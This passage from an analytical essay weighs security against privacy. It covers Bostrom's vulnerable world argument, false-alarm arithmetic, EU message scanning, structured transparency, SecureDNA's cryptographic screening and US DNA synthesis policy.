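The calculation changes if the government had already decided to build a bomb and was about to expel the inspectors. Suppose that, even without a strike, the chance of an attempt would have been 40 percent and the chance of failing to detect it 50 percent. Any delay from a strike then reduces the danger, and the attackers lose no knowledge they would otherwise have kept.

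Iran in early 2025 fits neither description exactly. In March, American intelligence agencies said it was not building a nuclear weapon, and inspectors were still measuring its uranium at Natanz and Fordow. But its stockpile had no convincing civilian purpose, and Iran had limited inspections, kept Pickaxe Mountain closed, and left the IAEA's questions about undeclared sites unanswered. The strikes made a program that Iran had already partly hidden much harder to see.

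People who defend the strikes can also argue that delay gives the attackers time to negotiate or improve their defenses, and that the target's government may fall in the meantime and its successors open the sites, as in Syria. Satellites and spies can replace some of the information inspectors provided, particularly if the owner has to dig out a tunnel before using anything inside. An attacker that sees the digging can strike again.

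Satellites are much better at watching a known tunnel than at finding a small workshop. American surveillance of Isfahan may keep the uranium there out of Iran's reach for years. But if Iran moved some of it before the entrances collapsed, repeated strikes on Isfahan would not affect the missing part. An inspector with access to the stockpile could find out whether any was gone.

Repeated strikes also require control of the air. The American attack on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 involved 125 aircraft, and Israeli and American forces have since further damaged Iran's air defenses. A country with much better defenses could keep bombers away from its ventilation shafts and tunnel entrances, so its opponents might be unable to delay its weapons program even temporarily.

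## Whether finding hidden research requires giving up privacy

Satellites can't show whether somebody is growing a dangerous virus in a rented room. If one person could make a terrible weapon there, the only way to find it in time might be to watch everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

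Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. No government could have collected all the glass. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom thinks this was luck.

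His argument for surveillance has five steps.

1. Some future discovery may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with materials that are available everywhere.
2. A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves, so the threat of punishment would not deter them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one person in a million.
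3. Milder measures would not stop all of them. Censorship fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and controls on materials fail if the materials are already in every home.
4. Governments could then prevent disaster only by watching everyone closely enough to interrupt the preparations.
5. A single country that refused to do this could be the source of a catastrophe for all the others, so the surveillance would have to be worldwide.

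Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether such a technology exists, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

### The freedom tag

To show what step four might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers that classify the wearer's activity and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places covered by other sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and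 human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output.

The names are plainly ironic, and Bostrom warns that such a system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use it so that people with unusual beliefs had nowhere to hide. Even without punishment, people who thought everything was on the record might become timid and conventional. A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off until it was needed, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody might switch it fully on.

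He considers it anyway because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to build. A careful version built in calm times might also prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build in a crisis. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use, though he does not claim to know whether this would work.

A commenter on the forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread Bostrom as simply recommending mass surveillance. The complaint is fair, because Bostrom says the reason for surveillance is only about as strong as the chance that his hypothesis is true, and he gives no overall verdict. But he goes beyond a neutral thought experiment when he tells readers with influence over policing and global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only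 general protection.

### Whether the premises hold

No known technology fits the first premise. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed in the 1990s, but that is weak evidence of what a small group could do with much better tools. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the possibility of such technologies seriously. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he calls them "recipes for ruin" and argues that Buterin's program is a good start but has no answer to them.

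The second premise concerns motive, but an attacker also needs skill. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people had the motive, that would be 8,000 people. If one person in 10,000 had the necessary skill, and skill had nothing to do with motive, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.8. If better tools raised the skilled share to one in 100, the expected number would be 80. The danger may therefore grow quickly even if people become no more violent.

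Bostrom suggests that persuading half of these people to give up their plans might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is between 1 and 10,000, and is as likely to fall between 10 and 20 as between 4,000 and 8,000, or within any other doubling in that range. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 then prevents disaster only if the number needed is between those two figures, which has about a 7.5 percent chance.

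The fourth premise assumes that a monitor can recognize what it sees. Bostrom accepts that this depends on how long the preparations take and how much they resemble permitted work. Weapons research can look just like vaccine research, and the idea behind a new weapon may exist only in its inventor's head until the last few weeks.

Tags would also do little about governments' own weapons programs. Biopreparat's scientists worked for the Soviet state, which would have controlled their tags too. For dangerous governments, Bostrom proposes stronger global governance, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. But a country with an impregnable shield could refuse both the inspectors and the tags, and the system would work only if it covered every country.

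### Eight million false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people, because offenders are so rare. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and a monitor catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 offenders and about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 8,000 would be correct.

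Bostrom writes that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This monitor would implicate about 80 times as many innocent people per plotter. To meet his ratio, it could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in 81,000.

| Screening of 8 billion people | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per offender |
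|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 offenders, 0.1% false alarms** | 990 | 8 million | About 8,100 |
| **8,000 offenders (one in a million), 0.1% false alarms** | 7,920 | 8 million | About 1,000 |
| **1,000 offenders, one false alarm per 81,000 people** | 990 | 99,000 | 100 |
| **1,000 offenders, two independent checks with 0.1% false alarms each** | 980 | 8,000 | About 8 |

The best reply to this objection is in the last row. Before jailing anyone, police could run a second check of equal quality on everyone the first one flags, which would clear nearly all the innocent people. But two checks are seldom independent, and an amateur biologist with an incubator and a locked door may look guilty to both.

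The table also assumes that the monitor judges each person only once, but with freedom tags it would judge each wearer continuously. If it judged everyone again each day with the same error rate, there would be 8 million false alarms a day. If an investigator could clear one a day, 8 million investigators would have to be on duty each day.

The single check also misses ten of the 1,000 offenders, and the double check misses about twenty. That might be acceptable for burglary but not for a weapon that can kill billions. To have an even chance of catching all 1,000, a monitor could have no more than about a 0.07 percent chance of missing each one. Lowering the threshold for flagging people would catch more offenders, but it would also flag more innocent people.

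### Watching materials instead of people

Monitoring would flag far fewer innocent people if an attacker needs something that few people buy. Suppose a weapon requires an ingredient with only 100,000 customers, ten of whom are offenders. The monitor from the first example would flag about ten offenders and a hundred innocent people, and everyone who never buys the ingredient could go unmonitored.

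This works if the ingredient is necessary, has few ordinary uses and comes from few suppliers. Three candidates meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Input | Why it is worth watching | How someone might avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium and highly enriched uranium** | A bomb needs kilograms, and making them usually takes a reactor or a large plant | Produce the material at an undeclared site, as Iraq tried to do |
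| **Synthetic DNA** | Suppliers can check customers and compare orders with the genes of dangerous germs | Split the order, alter the sequence, buy a synthesis machine or start from a natural germ |
| **Large computing clusters** | Training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialized chips | Steal a finished model, or find a method that needs fewer chips |

Controls on fissile material have the best record. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. That record depends on enrichment staying difficult, so Bostrom advises against research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could shrink the plants that inspectors and satellites look for.

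He proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. He would add background checks for staff in some laboratories and stricter rules requiring suppliers to know their customers. These measures would catch people who need the suppliers, but they would not have caught Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to grow natural bacteria.

Computing power is easy to monitor while an AI system is in training but much harder to monitor afterward, because a thief can copy the finished model and run it on far fewer chips. Training also takes fewer chips as methods improve. If a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips to train today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, about 120 chips will be enough in four years.

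Controls on inputs may therefore be most useful for gaining time. Bostrom notes that a new technology may require special equipment and expertise for several years before ordinary people can use it. During those years, officials could watch a few laboratories while others worked on a defense. If no defense appeared and the ingredients became easy to get, officials could find hidden work only by surveilling people.

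### A system that could also find dissidents

A system able to find every hidden laboratory could also find every dissident. Dissidents and people who run hidden laboratories both meet in private, encrypt their messages and conceal what they buy. Because a laboratory could be in any room, the system would have to monitor every room, including those where people plan strikes or print banned newspapers.

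Rules about what the system may look for are weak protection, since a government that already has cameras everywhere can simply change the software. A radiation detector is safer because it can't be reprogrammed to read leaflets. The danger to dissidents depends heavily on which sensors are installed. If a government had to install new equipment in every home before it could hunt its critics, its critics would have some warning, but a software update might give them none.

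Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Such acts include mass murder, but in many societies they have also included heresy and homosexuality. His tag would also defeat encryption, because its camera would capture what the wearer typed and read.

Recordings add to the danger. Nielsen quotes Buterin's observation that surveillance lets authoritarian governments allow a protest and then quietly go after the participants. With stored video, a new ruler could punish people for what they did before he came to power. A ruler who also had a loyal automated police force and a border that no foreign army could cross might be safe from nearly everything that has brought down dictators.

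Nielsen also describes a puzzle that counts somewhat against this fear. Apple, Google and Microsoft already run "extraordinary panopticons" and know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet they behave much better. He is largely unconvinced by the usual explanations, that companies can't imprison anyone and that customers can leave, because companies can legally do a good deal of harm and are very hard to live without. Courts, journalists and elected governments may also restrain these companies. A dictator would remove those restraints and might take over the data.

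Supporters of surveillance can reply that privacy is worthless to a dissident who dies in an engineered epidemic. That reply would be strong if such a weapon were cheap and nothing less intrusive could stop it. But outsiders already had leads on both Aum and the Soviet biological program, and either failed to use them or could not act on them. More searches based on suspicion might have exposed Aum sooner without a camera on every citizen. These cases are less reassuring about the lone attacker Bostrom has in mind, who would leave fewer such clues.

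### Scanning messages on people's own phones

The European Union has spent more than four years arguing about a much narrower kind of search, the scanning of private messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message. Software on the phone can get around this by checking the message before encrypting it, which is called client-side scanning.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that would have allowed this. Mondaq's *Chat Control*, titled after the proposal's nickname, explains that a court or independent authority could have ordered a company to scan its users' messages. An order could have lasted up to two years for abuse images and up to one year for grooming, in which adults approach children for sexual purposes.

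Software finds known abuse images by computing a digital signature for each picture and comparing it with a database of signatures from confirmed material. New images and grooming are harder to detect because an AI system has to classify the content. Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul European a prelungit Chat Control până în 2028* cites a European Parliament study that found the technology accurate for known images but not reliable enough for unknown ones. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of a billion innocent pictures a day would produce a million false alarms.

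*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and other computer scientists, 2021) sets out the main objections to scanning on users' devices. It argues that such scanning creates serious privacy and security risks for everyone, while its help to the police is doubtful. The scanning can fail, criminals can evade it and people in power can abuse it. The paper also rejects the claim that keeping part of the process on the user's own phone makes it safe. If an official added the signature of a banned cartoon to the list, the phone would search for that too, and the user couldn't tell, because users can't turn the signatures back into pictures.

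There are also serious arguments for scanning. According to the EU's current interim law, the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), voluntary scanning by companies helps to identify and rescue victims. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organization, defends matching known images as effective and compatible with privacy.

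*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* reports that Parliament opposed scanning encrypted messages and that the member states also rejected it after years of negotiation. A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules still let companies scan messages voluntarily, but it expired on April 3, 2026. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reports that on July 9, members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favor of rejecting a new exemption, but rejection needed 360 votes and failed. Parliament did add protection for encryption.

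The interim law, which runs until April 3, 2028, lets companies scan unencrypted messages. It excludes anything that is, has been or will be end-to-end encrypted. Excluding messages that will be encrypted rules out scanning them on the phone before they are sent.

The permanent law was still unsettled at the start of December 2026. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of it. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let device scanning back in. Breyer (2026), a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the scanning plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*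 that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter opposing them. The member states' ambassadors met on December 2, and the negotiators had scheduled talks for December 8 that they hoped would be the last.

Parliament wants companies to search only the messages of specific suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. This protects people whom nobody has reason to suspect. The same limits would hamper a search for hidden weapons research, because the offender may have given no reason for suspicion and the weapon may not resemble anything on a list.

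### Brin, Nielsen and Garfinkel

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks the public should be able to watch the authorities who watch them. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he describes two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the footage. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. Brin thinks cameras will spread whether or not people want them, so people should fight for the second kind of city.

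Giving everyone access to surveillance footage does not give everyone equal power. A citizen who films an officer beating someone still needs a court that will punish the officer, and the subjects of an impregnable tyranny may see everything their ruler does without being able to stop him. Brin's idea also suits streets better than laboratories, because public video of someone making a terrible weapon could teach viewers to make it. A government would run less risk by being open about the monitoring itself. It could publish how many people its system flagged, how many it searched and how many turned out to be innocent.

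Nielsen has suggested looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", monitoring that comes with convincing evidence that it does only what the public agreed to. This is more a goal than a finished design. A proof about one system would not rule out a second, secret one, or show whether the agreed rules were good. Nielsen also thinks the only sensible way to govern recipes for ruin is probably to remain ignorant of them, but a monitor that looks for a particular recipe needs some description of it, and whoever wrote that description would face Szilard's dilemma.

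Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, argues in his talk *The Future of Surveillance* (2018) that better technology can reduce the conflict between privacy and security. Much of the conflict arises because crude searches reveal far more than the searcher needs. A guard who opens a suitcase to look for a bomb also sees the owner's medicine and letters, whereas a trained dog reveals only whether the suitcase smells of explosives. Software could examine private data and output a single finding, and cryptographic methods could keep the rest hidden even from the people running the search.

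This is a good answer to people who assume that every gain in security requires giving up an equal amount of privacy. It works best when searchers can say exactly what they are looking for. Trainers can teach a dog to recognize explosives because they have samples, but they have no sample of a weapon that only its inventor has thought of. A monitor looking for such a weapon would have to report anything unusual, so it would also report many harmless people.

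## How structured transparency works

Structured transparency means arrangements that let a party learn an agreed fact from private information and nothing else. For example, a bomb scanner that showed a guard only a red or green light would reveal as little about a suitcase as Garfinkel's sniffer dog does. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Garfinkel co-wrote, sets out a framework for designing such arrangements.

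The framework starts from three common problems. The copy problem is that an owner who shares information loses control over what the recipient does with it. The bundling problem is that it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. A woman who shows a doorman her driver's license to prove her age also reveals her name and address, and she can't show him only the birth date cut from the card because it would prove nothing. The third, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem, is that an independent overseer could prevent misuse but would have to see everything, and somebody would then have to oversee him.

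All three arise in screening DNA orders. A company that makes DNA needs to know whether an order contains part of a dangerous germ. The customer's sequence may be a valuable trade secret, so she doesn't want an outside screener to read it. The screener doesn't want to hand its list of hazards to every DNA company, because one of them might leak it.

### The five parts of the framework

| Part | What it guarantees | What it means in DNA screening |
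|---|---|---|
| **Input privacy** | People can process information without seeing it | The screener checks an order without learning the sequence |
| **Output privacy** | The recipient of a result cannot work backward to the private information | The DNA company cannot reconstruct the hazard list from the answers |
| **Input verification** | Information comes from a trusted source or has a stated property | A vaccine laboratory's permit really comes from its biosafety officer |
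| **Output verification** | The processing followed the agreed rules | "No match" means that the system searched the whole list |
| **Flow governance** | Everyone with a stake has some assurance that the agreed use will continue | No single official can change what the system looks for |

A system can have some of these parts and lack others. A sealed ballot gives a voter input privacy, for example, but if nobody can check the count, she can't know whether the announced result is right. With paper records, privacy and verification usually conflict, because an auditor has to read the accounts to check them. Cryptography can reduce this conflict.

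### How SecureDNA checks an order

An international group of biologists and cryptographers designed SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, and a foundation launched it in late 2022. According to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), the system aims to keep each order secret from everyone except the customer and the DNA company, and the hazard list secret from everyone except its curator. The company has to know the sequence to make it, so the system protects the customer only from the screener.

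The company and the screener could compare codes instead of sequences. A hash function turns any text into a code that nobody can directly turn back into the text. But anyone who could compute the codes could also compute them for every published genome and look for matches, so the codes have to depend on a secret key, and neither side should hold the whole key.

The principle works like this with very small numbers.

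1. The company represents a short stretch of the order as a number, say 2. It picks a random number, say 3, and sends the key servers 2³, which is 8.
2. The servers apply their secret key, say 5, and return 8⁵, which is 32,768.
3. The company removes its random number by taking the cube root. This gives 32, which is 2⁵.
4. The company sends 32 to a database that stores the hazards in the same form, and the database reports whether 32 is there.

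The servers have received only the number 8, and the company has never seen the key. With numbers this small, either side could guess the other's secret, so the real system uses enormous numbers and arithmetic that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

Several servers can also share the key. If one holds 2 and another holds 3, the first returns 8² and the second returns 8³, and the company multiplies the two to get 8⁵. SecureDNA uses a more flexible version called Shamir secret sharing, in which a set number of servers must cooperate and the shares held by any smaller group reveal nothing about the key. This is a form of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their private inputs.

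| Step | Who learns what | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| **The customer places an order** | The DNA company learns the sequence | The sequence, from everyone else |
| **The company sends disguised stretches to the key servers** | The servers learn how many stretches there are | The sequence |
| **The servers apply the key** | The company gets a code for each stretch | The key |
| **The company sends the codes to the database** | The database operator learns which codes match | The parts of the order that match nothing |
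| **The database answers** | The company learns whether the order contains a listed hazard | The rest of the list |
| **The customer shows a permit, if she has one** | The company learns which hazards she may order | Her permit, from other customers |

Each answer also reveals a little about the list, so the system limits how many questions a company can ask. Cryptographers had already proved the underlying mathematics secure, but Sherman and colleagues found that the limit was weak because the database and the key servers could not reliably verify who was contacting them. A later version of the software fixed the problem. SecureDNA's developers also said they rely partly on monitoring for unusual behavior, using code they have not published, so outsiders cannot check that part.

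The developers and their examiners disagreed about how much the list's secrecy matters. The developers thought it fairly unimportant, except for newly discovered hazards, because most known hazards are already in public documents. Sherman and colleagues replied that a much simpler system would be enough if the list did not need to be secret.

Flow governance is probably SecureDNA's weakest part. The foundation generates the key, creates the certificates that identify every participant, and releases the software. Splitting the key among servers protects customers from one dishonest server, but they still have to trust the foundation.

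### Speed and error rates

SecureDNA, one of the screening tools listed by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, can flag a match as short as 30 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. About a billion billion (4³⁰) sequences of that length are possible. Even if SecureDNA checked for a billion of them, a random stretch of 30 would match one only about once in a billion tries. But real DNA isn't random, and harmless organisms share some stretches with dangerous ones, so most false alarms come from this similarity rather than chance.

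SecureDNA works in near real time, and its developers have tried it on 67 million base pairs of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. The maker of a commercial tool, FAST-NA Scanner, claims it checks more than 10,000 base pairs a second with fewer than 2 percent false positives. At that speed, 67 million base pairs would take just under two hours. According to Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner*, the biotechnology company has built SecureDNA into its design software, so a scientist can check a sequence before ordering it.

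Since August 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has offered DNA companies a monthly test. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a set of 1,000 sequences: 200 hazardous, 200 harmless and 600 that do not count toward the score. By July 2026 the median company caught 96.75 percent of the hazardous sequences, and the median accuracy was 97.88 percent. A company with both scores would miss six or seven of the hazardous sequences and wrongly flag about two of the harmless ones.

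The test allows far more false alarms than misses. To pass, a company must catch more than 95 percent of the hazards but needs an overall accuracy of only 75 percent. A company that caught all 200 hazards could wrongly flag 99 of the harmless sequences and still pass. The companies tested were volunteers, so they may be more careful than the rest. The scores also do not measure SecureDNA separately from other tools.

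A company that finds a match must then decide whether to fill the order. NIST makes reference material for diagnostic tests, and in 2025 it placed twelve orders for DNA containing fragments of pox viruses. For nine of the orders, the company made further inquiries before supplying anything. For the other three it made none, because it did no screening, judged the sequence safe or recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. Private computation can speed up the first check, but somebody still has to find out who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

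### What the other tools guarantee

Homomorphic encryption would let a customer send her encrypted order to a screener, whose computers would compare it with the list without decrypting it. They would return an encrypted answer that only the customer could read. The DNA company would then need proof that she had reported the answer honestly. Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that homomorphic encryption took heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, and that multiparty computation took less but required the parties to exchange many more messages.

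A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Suppose a woman wants to convince a color-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colors. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which color.

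A DNA company could use a proof of this kind to show a regulator that it had screened every order in a file, without revealing any of the orders. The proof would not show that the file was complete.

Differential privacy protects people when somebody publishes statistics about them. Suppose a regulator asks 100 DNA companies whether they shipped an unscreened order last year. Each company tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the company answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the company tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A company that shipped an unscreened order will answer "yes" 75 percent of the time, and a company that didn't will answer "yes" 25 percent of the time. If 40 companies answer "yes", the regulator can estimate that about 30 shipped unscreened orders, but it can't be sure from any one answer whether that company did.

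A "yes" is three times as likely from a guilty company as from an innocent one. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, so here ε is about 1.1, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If the regulator asks again and the companies toss new coins, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from a guilty company, so the regulator has to limit how often it asks. Differential privacy is a good way to publish how often a monitoring system raises alarms, but it can't find a single hidden laboratory, because it is designed to make every individual hard to identify.

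Secure hardware uses a processor with a sealed area, called an enclave, that runs a program on data the computer's owner cannot read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running, which a customer can check before sending her order. Enclaves are usually much faster than homomorphic encryption, but users have to trust the manufacturer and hope the chip has no flaws. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted secret keys from Intel's enclaves. Once somebody finds a flaw, every machine with the same chip may be vulnerable.

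### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", thinks these tools could provide security without general surveillance. In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), he argues that people who see only a choice between invasive surveillance and vulnerability tacitly assume that whoever collects information can also read it and use it freely. He sketches a system for detecting plans for hijackings, bombings or biological attacks.

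1. AI systems work inside a secure boundary, where they have access to rich sources of data and can follow any clue.
2. They can report only specific signs of a threat to people outside the boundary.
3. Investigators can ask a limited number of questions, each about a particular case.
4. Substantial evidence of a serious threat gives them access to more information, much as a subpoena does.
5. The people who decide whether to act receive only what bears on the case.

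Other controls could seal records after a set time, remove names, or require several officials to approve a sensitive search. Drexler points out that banks, health services and census offices already use some of these methods. He acknowledges that a large system would be complex, have more ways to fail and have to earn people's trust.

This would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags, because software could run further checks on a suspect before any human saw a name. But hiding innocent people's data would not by itself reduce false alarms or help the system recognize an unfamiliar weapon.

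Limits on the number of questions also protect a large population better than a small opposition. In a country of 50 million people, investigators who could open 1,000 files a year would need 50,000 years to open everyone's file. If the country had 500 active dissidents, they could open every dissident's file twice in the first year. The rules therefore also have to limit who can be investigated, and someone has to enforce both limits.

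Drexler's system would also need far more data than SecureDNA, which handles only sequences that customers have already sent to a DNA company. To follow any clue, his AI systems would need records of people's messages, purchases and movements, and anyone who later removed the boundary would have all of that data. *Defense-favoured coordination* describes a related hope that people will share sensitive information with secure AI intermediaries, which would help them cooperate without revealing it to each other. Somebody would also have to oversee these intermediaries.

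### Who chooses the question and who can widen it

A system can enforce an agreed flow of information perfectly and still serve a bad purpose. Trask and colleagues ask for whom an "ideal" flow is ideal, since a system's designers and the people it affects may want different things. A dictator could use the same cryptography to learn whether each citizen had read a banned newspaper and nothing else about them, which would be enough to arrest those who had.

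People can also widen an initially reasonable question, sometimes for good reasons. DNA screening traditionally looks for sequences that resemble known hazards. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that an American standard due on October 13, 2026 would require companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble a known hazard. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not published its promised guidance on how to do this.

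The change responds to AI's ability to design proteins unlike any in nature. But it is much harder to tell what a sequence does than what it looks like. When NIST, Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience tested AI-designed versions of harmless proteins, they found that a design could have the right predicted shape without keeping the original's function. A screener that checks for function may therefore flag many sequences that would do nothing.

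A secret hazard list makes a bad change easier to hide. If an official added a gene from a crop that the government wanted to ban, customers and DNA companies couldn't know until somebody ordered that gene. The same problem arises if someone adds a banned cartoon to the list that a phone searches for. One remedy would be to require several independent biologists to sign each new entry, and to publish a zero-knowledge proof that every entry had enough signatures. The system could also publish the number of entries and flagged orders. These measures would expose an official who acted alone, but they wouldn't help if the biologists were afraid to refuse.

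### The American policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a new policy on DNA screening, which will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more letters with a NIST-verified screener. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

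The policy makes NIST responsible for the list and for the algorithm that determines what is dangerous. One standard should be easier to test than different rules at each company, but it also lets a single government agency decide what screening looks for. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also warns that regulated companies will gain too much influence over the rules.

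Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will keep records for at least eight years. Reporting a flag fits Drexler's model, in which evidence of a threat gives investigators access to more information. Keeping the records is harder to reconcile with that model. They could help the police trace an attacker. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that this is one reason the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. But a later government could search eight years of old orders for another purpose, even if the original screener could never read them.

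The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and coverage abroad is even thinner. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set a target of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen by 2030. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to identify hazards correctly in realistic tests, without making DNA expensive or slow to obtain for legitimate customers.

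### False inputs

Cryptography can show that a computer processed its inputs correctly, but not that the inputs were true. SecureDNA checks the sequence that the company submits, so its answer is useful only if the company makes that same sequence. To address this, the new American policy requires benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's laboratory, to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Checking the input then depends on the machine's hardware and software, which NIST or somebody else has to inspect.

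A watermark can provide another kind of input verification. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that marks AI-designed proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and different chains can often do the same job. According to *Google встроила водяные знаки прямо в структуру белков, созданных ИИ* (2026), the system uses a secret key to suggest an amino acid at each position, and the design program accepts it only if it suits the protein's structure. Someone with the key can later count how many positions match the suggestions.

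The result is a probability, and it is more reliable for long proteins. Suppose an unmarked protein matches the key at 10 percent of positions by chance, and a marked one at 30 percent. At a length of 500 amino acids, the unmarked protein would have about 50 matches and the marked one about 150, so they are easy to tell apart. At a length of 20, they would have about two and about six, and an unmarked protein would have six or more about 1 percent of the time.

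Google would give keys to universities and large biotechnology companies, so DNA suppliers could clear their orders quickly and spend more time on unfamiliar ones. But the watermark shows only that a trusted laboratory designed the protein, not that the protein is safe. It would not expose a government laboratory like Biopreparat's if that laboratory held a key. Small laboratories without keys would also face more questions than large ones.

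### Key holders under pressure

Dividing a key among several people makes abuse harder, because a corrupt official needs all of them, or a set number of them, to agree. If five people must approve a search and each has an independent 50 percent chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that all five do is about 3 percent. But a government can pass one law that requires all five to cooperate, or arrest them on the same night. Their chances of giving in are then no longer independent, so five keyholders may give little more protection than one.

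*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* argues that a state which keeps expanding what it can see eventually loses the consent and cooperation its power depends on. This is a persuasive reason for restraint if a government needs willing taxpayers and officials. But a ruler with automated police and an impregnable border needs much less cooperation, so he would lose less by seizing the keys.

Key holders in several countries could each have a share of the same key, so that a new dictator in one country could not search the data alone. But foreigners could then block a search that the country urgently needed. The arrangement would also protect only data that the dictator could not collect again himself, since he could order domestic companies to send him unencrypted copies of everything from then on.

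## Verifying rivals without exposing their secrets

Rival governments have no shared court or police force to make them keep a treaty, so each wants proof that the other is complying. But the evidence may include secrets such as the design of a warhead or the layout of a military base. A government that wants others to trust it therefore needs a way to prove its compliance without revealing those secrets.

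### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans making or using chemical weapons. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces it mainly by reviewing members' declarations, inspecting the sites they declare, investigating reports of chemical attacks, and carrying out challenge inspections at a member's request.

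Routine inspections are cooperative. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, and its routine teams worked to confirm what countries had declared. A challenge inspection, by contrast, can go anywhere in a member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused country has no right to refuse.

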